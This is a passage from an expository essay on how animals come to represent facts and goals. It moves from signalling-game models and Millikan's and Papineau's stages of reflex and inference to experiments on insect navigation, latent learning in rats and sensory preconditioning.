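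The two kinds of receiver lose different amounts of information. Before the change, each pair of signals carries two bits about the act. Afterwards, half of all pairs contain the new word. The standard receiver gets no information from these pairs, so its average falls from two bits to one. A receiver that understood the parts would still get one bit from each of them, so its average would fall only to 1.5. In Freeborn's simulation, the standard receiver lost almost a full bit.

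Freeborn then builds receivers that do learn the parts. One of them has an urn for each single signal, so a success with "red dress" adds a ball to the "red" urn and another to the "dress" urn. But if the receiver chose acts in proportion to the balls, it would respond correctly to "red dress" only about half the time, because the "red" urn also fills up with balls for red suits and the "dress" urn with balls for blue dresses. Freeborn therefore adds a rule that strongly favours the act with the most balls. With this rule the players reach a perfect code, and changing "red" to "rouge" loses only about half a bit of information.

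He also describes a receiver that keeps records of both whole messages and their parts. It reaches a perfect code as often as the standard receiver does. It too loses only about half a bit if it assumes that a new word is independent of the old ones, but almost a full bit if it doesn't.

Freeborn may seem to have built the solution into his receivers. He replies that they are more general learners, which could also learn to combine signals in other ways, such as with "or" instead of "and". This seems right, but no selection pressure in his models favours such receivers over standard ones. He mentions a model by Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms that does include such a pressure. In that model, each signal sent reduces the players' payoff, so they learn to send a single signal when one is enough, and the receiver learns what each signal means separately.

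The animal in the clearing could also work in either way. It could have four separate habits, one for each combination of signal and need, or it could register where things are and use that together with its need. Its behaviour would be the same in both cases until a new need arose. Suppose it is cold for the first time, and the only warm rock is always beside the water. An animal with four habits would have to learn from scratch what to do at each signal, while an animal that registers where things are could already tell from the signal where the water was, and would only have to learn that there is warmth beside it. Only the second animal uses the signal as a premise, and we can't tell which kind of animal we have from the amount of information the signal carries about the act. The same doubt applies to Chen's receiver, whose rule responds to the whole message at once.

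### Signals inside one animal

So far the senders and receivers have mostly been separate animals, but beliefs and desires belong to a single animal. Planer and Godfrey-Smith argue that the same kind of model can apply within an organism, with sense organs as senders and muscles as receivers. Memory also fits the model, since an animal leaves traces that guide it later.

The games assume that sender and receiver have common interests, which is more plausible within an organism than between animals. An animal's eye and legs survive or die together, so there is little conflict of interest between them. Separate animals often want different things, and this makes signals harder to sustain. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a computer search through hundreds of thousands of three-state games, in which the degree of common interest strongly predicted whether informative signals could persist.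 Surprisingly, such signals could persist in a few games where sender and receiver ranked the acts in exactly opposite orders.

Planer and Godfrey-Smith also warn that the model fits brains only partly. A hormone is quite like a signal, because one organ releases it and others respond. But neurons filter and combine information as well as carrying it, and they produce new patterns of activity, so it is often unclear where the sender stops and the receiver starts. People are also quick to see signs in anything that resembles one, which makes it easy to describe a brain as though it contained little speakers and listeners.

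This extra processing could help to explain how separate representations of fact arose. Planer and Godfrey-Smith imagine an animal that hides food and has to work out which of two items it hid more recently. If a stronger connection between neurons always stands for a more recent item, the animal only has to compare two strengths. If the internal signs have no such order, it has to learn the answer for every possible pair. Structured signs therefore reduce the computation needed, which makes it worthwhile to represent more facts. Planer and Godfrey-Smith suggest that structured signs may be common inside animals even though they are rare in signals between animals.

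Lewis's criterion is harder to apply inside an animal. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects that the brain systems he studies involve no deliberation in the ordinary sense. He relies on functions instead, much as Millikan does. On his account, an internal state is directive if its *bringing about* some condition helps explain how the system does what evolution or learning shaped it to do. A state is descriptive if the explanation depends on the condition *being the case* when the state occurs, for some reason other than the state producing it.

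A state can meet both definitions. The brain's command to raise the right arm causes the arm to rise, and it also causes muscles in the legs and trunk to brace the body before any sensation of the movement arrives. Bracing helps because the arm is about to rise, and it would help just as much if the command only predicted the movement without causing it. So the command both directs the arm's movement and describes it. Shea concludes that the distinction between describing and directing can't simply be a matter of whether a state carries more information about the world or about the act, though he thinks the two usually go together.

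Shea's definitions also avoid the consequence that Artiga draws from Millikan's account, that every representation would have directive content. A belief may help to produce a huge variety of acts. But the condition that any one of these acts occurs is too mixed to explain how the animal succeeds, so on Shea's account it isn't part of the belief's content as a directive.

Shea finds purely descriptive and purely directive states even in fairly simple circuits. Mante and colleagues (2013) studied a task in which the right choice between left and right depends on a display's colour in some trials and on its motion in others. One state in the prefrontal cortex tracks both colour and motion, and another tracks which of them currently matters. Together they produce a third state, which drives the choice. This is much like the clearing, with the display in place of the layout and the feature that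 matters in place of hunger or thirst. Shea counts the first two states as purely descriptive and the third as purely directive.

Separate states of this kind are still far from beliefs and desires. Shea lists several abilities that people have but that none of the signalling games requires, such as noticing when a goal has been reached, using the same internal item sometimes to describe a condition and sometimes to aim at it, and deciding between conflicting goals.

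The games also have nothing much like a desire. Their commands specify an act, such as driving the prey or going left, while a desire for water does not specify what to do. In the clearing, hunger and thirst are just conditions that the modeller assigns to the receiver. The payoffs and equilibria would be the same whether the receiver represented water as a goal or had a bodily state that switched one set of responses on and another off.

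## Proposed stages from reflex to reasoning

In the clearing game, the modeller decides whether the receiver is hungry. A real animal's hunger can affect what it does only if some signal of that hunger reaches the systems that control behaviour. In *Some Different Ways to Think*, Millikan treats the appearance of such a signal as the first step away from undivided representations.

### From the nipple reflex to affordances

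A newborn rat pup turns and sucks whenever a nipple touches its face, even if it isn't hungry. A frog never outgrows this stage, and it flicks its tongue at a passing fly even when its stomach is full. In both animals, a detector's signal indicates that something is there and directs a response to it unconditionally.

A few days later the pup sucks only when it is hungry. Millikan supposes that the nipple detector still responds to every nipple, but its signal now reaches the nerves that control sucking only if a hunger signal lets it through.

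By Millikan's definitions, the hunger signal is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation, because it both describes the body as short of food and directs the pup to feed. But while the fly detector's signal is enough to make a healthy frog launch its tongue at the fly, a healthy pup's hunger may achieve nothing if there is no nipple to find. The pup can now have an end without the means to it, although a drive like this is still much cruder than a desire. Millikan gives a similar example of small animals that run for cover when a shadow glides over the ground. The shadow directs them to hide, but they can do so only if they also perceive a hiding place.

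When the pup is full, its nipple detector has only a conditional directive function. Millikan calls the detector's state a "pushmi-possible-pullyu" representation and identifies it with the perception of an affordance. Gibson's idea that animals perceive possibilities for action is puzzling because a mere possibility can't affect a sense organ. Millikan's account removes this puzzle. The nipple affects the pup's face, and the resulting state counts as perceiving a possibility because of what it would make the pup do if the pup were hungry.

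Millikan resists crediting the full pup with a belief that there is a nipple here, because the state's only function is to lead to sucking in the right circumstances. The pup perceives the nipple only as something to suck, not as an object that might matter to it in other ways. The gate also doesn't enable the pup to remember the nipple and return to it two hours later, an ability that would have made the hen's chick look more like a believer.

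The rat pup is weaker evidence than it may seem. It would behave the same way if hunger switched the detector itself on and off, in which case a full pup would perceive no affordance at all. The change also happens within one animal's first days, so it is evidence about development. It still suggests that a fairly small change in a nervous system can turn an unconditional reflex into a conditional one, so this step could plausibly have evolved.

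Danón's *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees* (2016) distinguishes a further grade, in which an animal perceives several affordances in one object. Chimpanzees use leaves as sponges, napkins and cushions. What a chimpanzee does with a leaf depends on its current needs, whereas the pup has only one response to a nipple. Danón adds that such an animal may still be unable to recombine what it represents. It could see a leaf as a possible hat and a stone as a possible hammer without being able to think of the leaf as a hammer.

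### Chains and hierarchies of affordances

An animal is usually not in a position where a single response will get it what it needs. Animals that don't move about wait for the right moment, and a frog improves its chances by sitting where flies gather. Other animals do better by following one affordance to a place where they are likely to meet the next. For example, when something touches a baby's cheek, the baby turns towards it, which makes a nipple more likely to touch the baby's mouth.

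Millikan points out that such a chain is useful if the product of its steps' probabilities exceeds the probability that the opportunity will turn up anyway. Suppose an animal in dry scrub has a 5% chance of finding fruit where it stands. Going downhill leads to a stream half the time, following the stream leads to fruit trees 60% of the time, and the trees are in fruit half the time. The chain then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is three times as good as staying put, if we ignore the effort of walking. The animal only has to go downhill when it is hungry and sees a slope, and follow the stream when it is hungry and sees the stream, without representing the stream as a means to fruit.

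Millikan also discusses a story about snakes that can use only sight to chase mice, only warmth to strike them and only smell to swallow them. She warns that the story is largely apocryphal, but nothing rules out such a snake. It could live on mice without ever representing what it chased and what it swallowed as the same thing.

Chains can also branch. A drive such as hunger makes a set of responses ready, and some of those make others ready in turn. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel calls this a *lattice hierarchy* because one response can serve several drives, as running serves both hunger and fear. If what the animal meets along the way strengthens or weakens each response by the right amount, the animal will tend to take the branch with the best prospects. It could then reach food from many different starting points, and might well appear to be planning its route. In Millikan's view,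 it would be natural to say that such an animal doesn't think, because it never draws a conclusion from two representations. If she is right, flexible behaviour alone is poor evidence of beliefs and desires.

### Papineau's series of simple creatures

Papineau begins *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) with his thoughts one morning. He needed a haircut and wouldn't have another chance for two weeks. The barber down the road would want to talk about philosophy, so Papineau had better go to Camden Town. The tube would be crowded, but it was a nice day, so he could walk, which meant putting on these shoes now.

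He approaches reasoning of this kind through a series of much simpler creatures, each of which follows a slightly more complicated rule. The rules are easy to state if B is a behaviour, C is a condition that the creature can detect and D is a drive, such as hunger:

1. Do B.
2. If C, do B.
3. If C and D, do B.
4. If several rules like the third apply at once, follow the one whose drive is strongest.
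5. Do the same, but with rules acquired from experience of what has worked.

Even a creature that follows the first rule might survive. Todd, Wilson and colleagues simulated creatures without any sensors and found that evolution could shape their behavior well enough to keep a population alive and reproducing. The frog and the newborn pup follow the second rule, and the older pup follows the third. The fourth rule deals with conflicts between drives, which a single gate can't resolve. An animal that is both hungry and thirsty and stands between a bush and a pool can't follow both of the rules that apply at once, so it needs some way to compare the strengths of its drives.

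Learning is a smaller step than it looks, because, as Papineau argues in *Human Minds*, the rules an animal learns from reward have a new source but work in the same way as innate ones. He imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when it is threatened. If a predator appears and there are no apples to hand, the primate won't shake a tree to get some, because only hunger leads it to shake trees. This is true whether it got the two habits from natural selection or from reward. In a sense it has the information that shaking produces apples and that apples repel predators, but it can't put the two together.

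In 2001 Papineau thought this limitation might separate other animals from humans. According to the abstract of his preprint *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition*, animals use only means they or their ancestors have used before, while humans can discover a new means by observation. *Human Minds* gives up a very similar claim because of Pavlov's dogs. A hungry dog approaches food it sees. If a bell regularly comes before food, the dog starts to approach when it hears the bell, though neither it nor its ancestors have gained from approaching a bell before. Papineau describes the dog as combining two pieces of information, that food follows the bell and that approaching food leads to eating. Almost all animals can learn this way, so new behaviour of this sort can't be what makes humans different.

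But "combining" may be too strong a word. Papineau himself suggests that the bell comes to activate the state that normally registers food, and if that is all that happens, an old response has only acquired a new trigger.

### Dennett's four kinds of creature

The philosopher Daniel Dennett classifies creatures by how they find better ways to behave. He thinks that all adaptive improvement comes from producing variants and keeping those that pass a test. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, sets out the four kinds:

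- *Darwinian* creatures improve only over generations. Mutation produces the variants, and survival is the test.
- *Skinnerian* creatures also try out behaviours during their lives and repeat the ones that bring rewards.
- *Popperian* creatures can test a behaviour in their heads before performing it, so that their bad ideas, as the philosopher Karl Popper put it, "die in our stead".
- *Gregorian* creatures use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have discovered.

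Dennett calls this arrangement a tower because each kind builds on the one below, and humans belong to all four.

The demands of the Popperian level depend on what counts as a test. Dennett sometimes counts an animal as Popperian if it uses any information from its surroundings to filter which new behaviours it tries, and by that standard fish qualify. Godfrey-Smith objects that ordinary Pavlovian conditioning already does this. He thinks a Popperian creature must be able to assess the consequences of an act it has not performed. Humans can do this, and possibly some mammals and birds can too. His standard seems better, because without an internal test the Popperian level adds no new form of trial and error to the tower.

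Godfrey-Smith also describes a kind of creature that Dennett leaves out. *Humean* creatures learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs did. They could do this even if they could not register whether anything was good or bad for them. Such an animal might learn that food follows the press of a lever, but this would give it no reason to press the lever. To learn to press it for food, the animal would need some way for the results of its acts to change what it does next. So an animal could in principle learn what predicts what without being able to learn which acts bring good results. Learning to predict doesn't give the Humean creature a use for pure facts, because its predictions help it only by triggering responses it already has.

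Evidence from invertebrates suggests that Pavlovian conditioning evolved before learning from reward. Godfrey-Smith draws on a 2013 survey of invertebrate learning by Perry, Barron and Cheng. Researchers have found conditioning in a huge range of animals, including a nematode worm with 302 neurons and a sea anemone. They have found learning from reward in bees, crabs and crickets, but not in spiders, wasps or any worm. The animals that learn from reward thus seem to be a subset of those that can be conditioned. The gaps in these findings may be misleading, though, because scientists seldom publish negative results and many experiments can be interpreted as either kind of learning.

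Godfrey-Smith thinks that beyond learning from reward, the tower turns into a network. Some animals deal with abstract relations, some imitate, some map their surroundings and some may understand causes, and these abilities have no fixed order. Bees, for example, can learn to choose the larger of two objects and apply the rule to new sizes, but they may have no real grasp of causes.

He illustrates causal understanding with an animal that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. A Humean creature could learn to expect fruit when it is windy. A Skinnerian creature could learn to shake branches, but only after happening to shake one. An animal that understood the cause could shake the branch itself the first time. Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a puzzle box that posed a similar problem, and two-year-old children found a shortcut that the crows missed. This fits Papineau's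 suggestion in 2001 that only humans discover new means by observation. However, researchers have reported imitation, which also involves learning from observation, in tortoises and stingrays, though it may depend only on ordinary association.

### Where the sequences disagree

Millikan and Papineau disagree about when inference begins. Papineau attributes rudimentary practical inference to any animal with drives. On his view, the older rat pup has a drive for food, a perception of a nipple and a disposition that represents sucking a nipple as bringing food, and together these lead it to suck. Millikan finds no inference in the pup, or even in an animal with a large lattice hierarchy. She thinks inference begins when an animal such as a bee combines an inner map with a perception of where it is.

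Papineau expects the objection that a disposition is not a representation. He replies that every disposition has some physical basis in the animal, which interacts with drives and perceptions just as a sentence-like premise would. But in his own example, the primate's disposition to shake trees works only with hunger, and the primate can't use the information for anything else. The disposition therefore contains no separate premise, by the standard that distinguished an undivided signal from a combined one. Papineau and Millikan could agree about everything the pup and the primate can and can't do, so much of their dispute seems to be about the word "inference".

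Millikan and Papineau also differ from Dennett about learning, which has its own level in his tower. Millikan thinks learning from reward only adds detail to the hierarchy of affordances, and Papineau thinks it leaves the structure of the rules unchanged. These views conflict less than they appear to, because Dennett is explaining how animals find good behaviour, while Millikan and Papineau are explaining what controls the behaviour once animals have it.

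The accounts disagree more about the order of the stages. According to *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents* (2019), Dennett holds that his four kinds of creature must have evolved in the order he gives. Godfrey-Smith accepts a fixed order only up to learning from reward, and considers even that order only likely. Papineau's rules become more complicated at each stage, but evolution need not have followed the same order. For instance, an animal could learn from reward before it could weigh hunger against thirst.

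Fossils don't establish any of these sequences. Millikan describes hers as a survey of ways of using inner representations that seem possible in principle. Fossils don't show whether a drive controlled whether a reflex operated, and it is unclear whether animals that lived before the Cambrian explosion, about 540 million years ago, could even be conditioned. The best evidence about the order of the stages comes from comparing living species, and so far it mostly concerns kinds of learning.

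The table combines the proposals and lists the stages roughly by how much each demands of the animal. The last three stages need not have evolved in that order.

| Stage | What the animal represents | What it combines | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind action (Papineau) | nothing | nothing | does the same thing whatever happens |
| Ungated reflex (Millikan, Papineau) | a condition and the response to it, in one state | nothing | responds when the condition occurs |
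| Gated reflex (Millikan, Papineau) | an affordance, and a need | the detection and the need | ignores what it doesn't currently need |
| Choice between needs (Papineau) | several affordances and several needs | detections and needs, with the needs compared by strength | serves the most pressing need |
| Hierarchy of affordances (Millikan) | affordances that lead to other affordances | each detection with the current drive | reaches one end from many starting points |
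| Pavlovian conditioning (Godfrey-Smith's Humean creatures) | that one event predicts another | a learned prediction and an existing response | responds to a sign of food as it does to food |
| Learning from reward (Dennett's Skinnerian creatures, Papineau) | which act has worked in which condition | a detection, a need and a learned rule | does things for which selection never shaped its ancestors |
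| Inner map (Millikan) | how places lie relative to one another | the map and a perception of where it is | takes a shortcut it has never taken |
| Testing in thought (Dennett's Popperian creatures) | what would follow from an act it has not performed | an imagined act, its expected result and a goal | chooses well without trying the act first |
| Social tools for thinking (Dennett's Gregorian creatures) | what others have discovered | their discoveries and its own | uses solutions it did not find itself |

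## Facts stored without a known use

Teleosemantics explains what a state represents by how an animal uses it. A rat pup that is full doesn't use its nipple detector, but it would if it were hungry. But someone who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites may have no use for the fact and no idea what would make it useful. Teleosemantics therefore has to explain how the state that stores this fact can have any content.

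Millikan points out that an animal could remember every affordance (opportunity for action) it had passed up and still have no pure facts. Its memory would be a list of things to suck, slopes to go down and places to hide, with each entry useful for only one kind of act.

### More information than the animal uses

Millikan argues that an animal with a visual system that can recognise things at a distance does best to use it for as many purposes as it can, because such recognition is difficult. The system has to work in poor light and from odd angles, and it has to ignore shadows and moving grass. An animal that eats mice and frogs and runs from snakes therefore does better to use one system for all three than to have a separate one for each. A state that registers a small animal to the left may then lead to a chase on one occasion and a retreat on another. The more purposes the state serves,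 the less definite its directive content becomes, while what it describes stays the same.

A system like this also picks up more information than its uses require. Suppose an eye sorts moving things by size, outline and manner of movement, with two values for each. It distinguishes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of thing, but the animal may have responses for only four of them, so the other distinctions are surplus information. Millikan's second step is to add a mechanism that tries out this surplus information or searches it for patterns. The animal then registers facts by design, before their uses are settled, and Millikan concludes that it has pure representations of fact.

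The searching mechanism helps solve the puzzle because it gives the surplus states a function, which is to be available. Without it, the surplus would be like tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age but don't represent it and can't misrepresent it. Once the surplus states have a function, their content can come from the same rules that connect the eye's other states with the world. An eye with general rules could register a kind of object that no ancestor had any use for, just as a bee dance can pick out a new spot. On this answer, content still comes from use, but from the use of the whole system rather than of each state.

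Past uses may fit more than one rule for what a state stands for. If an eye has only ever guided strikes at prey a metre away, its states could stand for how big a thing is or for how big it looks, which differ for more distant objects. An eye that also guides flight from distant predators has to allow for distance, which rules out the second reading. So a variety of uses probably helps to fix the content of the unused states, as well as making them more likely to exist.

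These states can also represent only how things relate to the animal itself. A frog's eye might register a round pebble in front of the frog, but it cannot register that a pebble is in front of another animal. Millikan thinks that animals overcome this limit by making maps.

### Maps and short cuts

Suppose a pond lies 300 metres north of a hive and a field of clover lies 400 metres east of the hive. A bee has often flown from the hive to each, but never from one to the other. If it has only a record of the paths it has taken, it can get from the pond to the clover by way of the hive, which is 700 metres. A map of where the places lie relative to one another would let it take the direct line, which is √(300² + 400²) = 500 metres. Recording the length of every trip wouldn't be enough to find the direct line, because that also depends on the angle between the trips.

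The advantage grows with the number of places. There are 45 direct routes (10 × 9 ÷ 2) between ten feeding places, and an animal that knows the ten positions can work out any of them. It will never need most of these routes, so a map stores a lot of information before there is any use for it.

To make a map, an animal has to place landmarks relative to other landmarks and leave room for places it has not visited. Millikan suggests that the geometry is innate and that experience fills in the landmarks. She also expects map-makers to do some exploring without a particular goal, though they will mostly record places likely to be of interest. The same strategy works for anything else that stays constant, such as the taste of lemons, which a person can learn from one lemon and expect in the next.

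Her main example is the bee's short cut. A bee carried to another part of its territory can take its bearings and then fly straight home. Edward Tolman, the psychologist who introduced the term "cognitive map", had treated short cuts by rats as evidence that they have such a map, although *Navigating space and the developing mind* points out that his experiment did not strictly prove it.

Experiments on ants have since shown that a short cut can arise in another way. Many animals navigate by *path integration*, keeping a running tally of their distance and direction from where they started. Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, trained ants in plain channels from which they could see a strip of sky but no landmarks. Feeder A was 4.5 metres from the nest and feeder B was 5.7 metres from it, in channels 45 degrees apart, so the feeders were 4.1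 metres from each other. After ten training runs, all from the nest, each ant reached A and found the feeder gone and a new channel open, which led towards B in one direction and away from it in the other.

Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on B's side, which would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. Ants that had visited only A showed no preference. The trained ants then searched more and more towards B. The narrow view of the sky distorts an ant's compass in a predictable way, and the ants' searches centred closer to where this distortion would place B than to its actual position.

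Voegeli and colleagues suggest that an ant at A recalls the distance and direction of B from the nest and walks until its running tally matches them. This takes it straight to B, though it has never stored how A and B lie relative to each other. Positions measured from one nest could be called a simple map, but an ant seems unable to find its position on that map by recognising a place. In preliminary tests, ants that experimenters carried from the nest to a familiar feeding place did not head for the other one.

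Bumblebees may come closer. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, trained walking bees for three days in a featureless arena, with polarised light from above as a compass. They then rotated the light by 90 degrees and carried some bees straight to the feeder, so these had no tally from an outward walk. The bees set off mainly at right angles to the true direction of the hive, in the direction that would have led home under the old light. With practice under the new light, bees stored a second direction and kept the first. Patel and colleagues propose that bees could attach such memories to familiar places and add them together to form a "vector map", without a single picture of the whole area.

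The evidence from flying honeybees is more suggestive and harder to interpret. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes experiments in which researchers caught bees leaving a feeder, released them elsewhere in their territory and followed them by radar. The bees first flew as if they had not been moved, then searched, and finally flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive. They could see neither place when they began the straight flight. But insects can also find their way from an unfamiliar spot by turning until the view best matches one they remember, which works because a distant skyline looks much the same from nearby places.

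In 2014 Cheeseman and colleagues tried to settle the matter by shifting bees' internal clocks, which misleads their sun compass. The displaced bees still got home, and the researchers took this as proof of a map. *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (Cheung, Collett and colleagues, 2014) disputed that conclusion. Menzel later argued in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (2023) that bees connect remembered views into a network of places. Wang, Chen and Menzel (2025) conclude that bees that have followed a dance expect the landmarks the dancer passed, although the dance gives only distance and direction.

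Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues, in *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* (2025), sent bees through short tunnels that pointed up to 45 degrees away from the food. On average the bees turned towards the food as they came out. For experienced foragers, though, this turn was too close to a return to the original bearing to distinguish the two. Hadjitofi and colleagues cite a 2025 review that leaves open whether flying bees can take short cuts by path integration alone.

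Researchers largely accept cognitive maps in mammals, but the bee's short cut is weaker evidence of one than Millikan took it to be. The ant at A and the displaced bee still count against the idea that these insects store only a list of habits, because both use what they have stored to set a course they have never taken. But neither case shows an animal storing a fact with no known use, because hives and feeders already mattered to these insects when they learned the locations.

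### Sterelny's decoupled representations

Millikan's explanation concerns how perception is built. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny looks instead at the environment in which an animal has to gather information. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, describes Sterelny's account as an idealised history, so it is not meant to record any one lineage.

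The simplest stage is detection by a single cue. Browne, in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, gives the example of ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to oleic acid, which decaying ants give off. This method takes few resources and works as long as the acid reliably indicates a corpse, but the ants would mistake anything else that smelled of the acid for a dead nestmate.

Other organisms often benefit from fooling an animal, as when prey hide or parasites disguise themselves. Sterelny thinks this favours *robust tracking*, in which an animal relies on several cues, so that if one misleads it, the others may not. For example, a reed warbler deciding whether to throw an egg out of its nest takes into account the egg's size, the timing and whether it has seen a cuckoo.

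Robust tracking improves the evidence for a response without adding new responses. *Response breadth* is Sterelny's term for the number of things an animal can do with what it registers. A vervet that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or become more alert. As response breadth grows, the state that tracks the eagle is no longer tied to any one response and becomes a decoupled representation, which Sterelny considers belief-like.

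Disguise seems to explain robust tracking better than it explains decoupling. The warbler is excellent at detecting cuckoo eggs, but it uses that information only to decide whether to keep an egg or throw it out. Something else must explain how one fact comes to have many uses. Sterelny conjectures that decoupled representations may have appeared only when great apes began to keep track of one another's minds. This would make sense if an ape could use what a rival knows to decide whether to share with it, hide from it or challenge it.

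Decoupling also affects which mistakes an animal can tolerate. Sterelny held that selection can favour an alarm that is often wrong, provided its mistakes do little harm, but that a state with many uses should simply be accurate. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* tests this with a model and finds that the first claim leaves out how common the danger is. Suppose a cautious alarm misses 5% of predators and gives a false alarm on 10% of safe occasions, while a calm alarm misses 10% of predators and gives a false alarm on 5% of safe occasions. A correct response is worth 1, a needless escape 0.5 and a missed predator 0.1.

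| How often a predator is present | Average payoff, cautious alarm | Average payoff, calm alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.953 | 0.943 |
| 1% of the time | 0.950 | 0.974 |

The calm alarm does better when predators are rare, even though missing a predator is just as harmful as before. The model supports Sterelny's second claim, as long as "more accurate" means better at avoiding one kind of error and no worse at avoiding the other.

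Critics have mainly attacked the idea of response breadth. Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that Sterelny's definition does not capture belief-like states, and that decoupled representations, properly understood, occur throughout multicellular animals. A broad effect can fall short of belief. Adrenaline, for example, changes what the heart, gut and muscles do, but no one would say it gives an animal a premise to reason from. Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny's account against Christensen, but concedes that it contains few details about how simple control shades into complex control.

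*Decoupled Representation* (2005) argues that an animal can have either breadth or decoupling without the other. One animal might choose among many responses using only what it currently perceives, with a separate cue for each. Another might consult a general-purpose memory to make a single yes-or-no decision.

Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, raises the related problem that the vervet may have separate states for an eagle overhead, in the middle distance and far away, each with its own fixed response, rather than one state with several responses. Sterelny can reply that the vervet's recognition of an eagle as such is still decoupled, but Papineau prefers a different test. A state is belief-like if it leads to different behaviour when combined with different motivations. For example, the sight of a fruit tree may lead a hot animal to lie in its shade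 and a hungry one to climb it. The state has no set effect of its own, but guides behaviour according to whichever motivation is active.

By this test, decoupled representations could be much older than great apes, but an animal can seem to use one object in several ways without having them. The animal under the tree might respond to the shadow when hot and to the fruit when hungry, without any internal state that represents the tree. Frogs seem to work like this. They use separate visual information to strike at prey and to get round obstacles, and brain damage can remove one ability and leave the other.

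Papineau thinks that some learning produces decoupling. He imagines a rat that, on hearing a bell, presses a lever if it is hungry and pulls a chain if it is thirsty. The rat's registration of the bell then serves two motivations. Yet two separate habits would produce the same behaviour, as they would in the clearing game. Papineau's test improves on response breadth, but a better test would be whether the animal can use what it has learned when a new need arises.

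General knowledge may be harder to decouple than knowledge of the current scene. Rats can tell whether food depends on pressing a lever. They stop pressing if food arrives just as often without it, but continue if a flash comes before each of the extra deliveries, as if they took the flash to explain those deliveries. Papineau and Sterelny agree that the experiments show the rats using this knowledge only to press levers. Papineau thinks this is because the rat's knowledge, like that of his apple-shaking primate, is only a disposition to act when hungry. He thinks most animals store most of their causal knowledge in this form.

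### Rats that learned a maze without a reward

Psychologists began testing for knowledge without a current use long before this debate. In 1929 H. C. Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six junctions. One group found food at the end from the first day. For the first six days, a second group found none there and was fed later each day in the home cage. These rats kept entering many blind alleys and seemed to learn little. On the seventh day they found food at the end of the maze, and the next day their errors fell sharply. They soon did about as well as the rats that had found food from the start. A third group, which first found food on the third day, improved just as abruptly.

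Tolman and C. H. Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a maze of 14 junctions. One group always found food, one never did, and a third found none until the eleventh day. The third group made roughly seven errors on that day and roughly three on the twelfth, about as few as the group that had always found food. Tolman called this *latent learning*. He thought the rats had been learning the layout all along and the food gave them a reason to use it.

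The results are strong evidence against the idea that all learning comes from reward. On the eleventh day, a rat took several wrong turns and then ate. If the food had strengthened whatever the rat had just done, it would have strengthened the wrong turns along with the right ones, so the rat could hardly have learned the whole route from one meal.

Associative theorists had several replies. The rats without food may still have had some reward, since leaving the maze was probably a relief, and even the group that never found food made somewhat fewer errors as the days passed. Repetition might also build the right habits without any food, because a rat that enters a blind alley has to turn back, so the last path it takes at each junction is always the correct one. Clark Hull, a leading behaviourist, came to think that the size of a reward affects how strongly an animal acts on a habit, not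 how strong the habit is. On this view the rats had already learned habits of turning before they found food, and the food made them act on those habits more strongly.

Another associative explanation is that the rats linked each place with the next, so that food at the end gave value to the places that led there. But accepting this explanation means accepting much of what Tolman wanted to show, because a link between two places is information about the maze and does not specify any act.

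In 1940, Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt tested this more directly with rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty during training. The rats ran in a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other, and went equally often to each. The experimenters then made some rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first trial, hungry rats tended to go to the food and thirsty rats to the water. This is very like the clearing game, except that the rats learned the layout when they needed neither food nor water. Since both groups had the same training, a single set of turning habits can't explain why they went different ways.

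Rats can store facts they don't currently need, but a strong need for something else may prevent it. Spence and Lippitt trained thirsty rats in a similar maze and later tested them when they were hungry. The rats went to the side where the water had been, and seemed to have learned nothing useful about the food they had repeatedly passed up. Other attempts to demonstrate latent learning had mixed results. Every rat has needed food and water before, but later experiments with salt-hungry rats used a need the animals had never felt.

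### Cues linked before either mattered

Rats in latent learning experiments may have found some reward in the maze. *Sensory preconditioning* largely avoids this problem because the animal first learns about two cues that lead to nothing. W. J. Brogden demonstrated it in dogs in 1939. He presented a bell and a light together 200 times, then paired one of them with a shock to the paw until the dog lifted its paw at that cue alone. When he then presented the other cue, which had never come with a shock, the dogs often lifted their paws. Dogs that had not first received the bell and light together hardly did so.

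In the first stage, neither the bell nor the light had any bearing on what the dogs should do, but the dogs must still have stored something that connected the two. Müller and colleagues found the same effect in honeybees in 2000, using pairs of odours, so it does not require a large brain.

Associative theories can explain it in at least three ways. In the oldest, both cues come to produce the same small reaction, such as a movement of the head. Shock training then links the feeling of that reaction to the paw movement, so either cue can set off the paw movement. In the second, the bell reminds the dog of the light, and the dog then expects a shock. In the third, the light reminds the dog of the bell during the shock training, and the remembered bell becomes linked to the shock directly, so the dog has nothing left to combine when it later hears the bell.

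Rizley and Rescorla obtained evidence for the chain in 1972. After the shock training, they repeatedly presented the cue that had been paired with the shock, but without the shock, until rats no longer feared it. The rats also lost their fear of the other cue, as they should if that fear depended on the chain. This doesn't exclude the third explanation, since a remembered cue could lose its link to the shock the same way it gained it.

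A 2012 study by Jones and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the third explanation. They used food instead of shock, and switched off part of the rats' frontal cortex only for the final test. The rats still responded to the cue that had come with food, but not to the cue that had come before that cue. If both cues had already acquired their own links to food, the rats should have responded to both. This suggests that rats normally connect the two pieces of information at the time of the test.

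A chain of associations is much simpler than reading about snails and remembering the facts for years, but its first link has the independence that Papineau asked for. Brogden's dogs learned a link between two neutral cues and later used it to avoid a shock, and the rats in the 2012 experiment used the same kind of link to get food. When the animals formed these links, nothing had yet determined what they would be used for, or whether they would be used at all.

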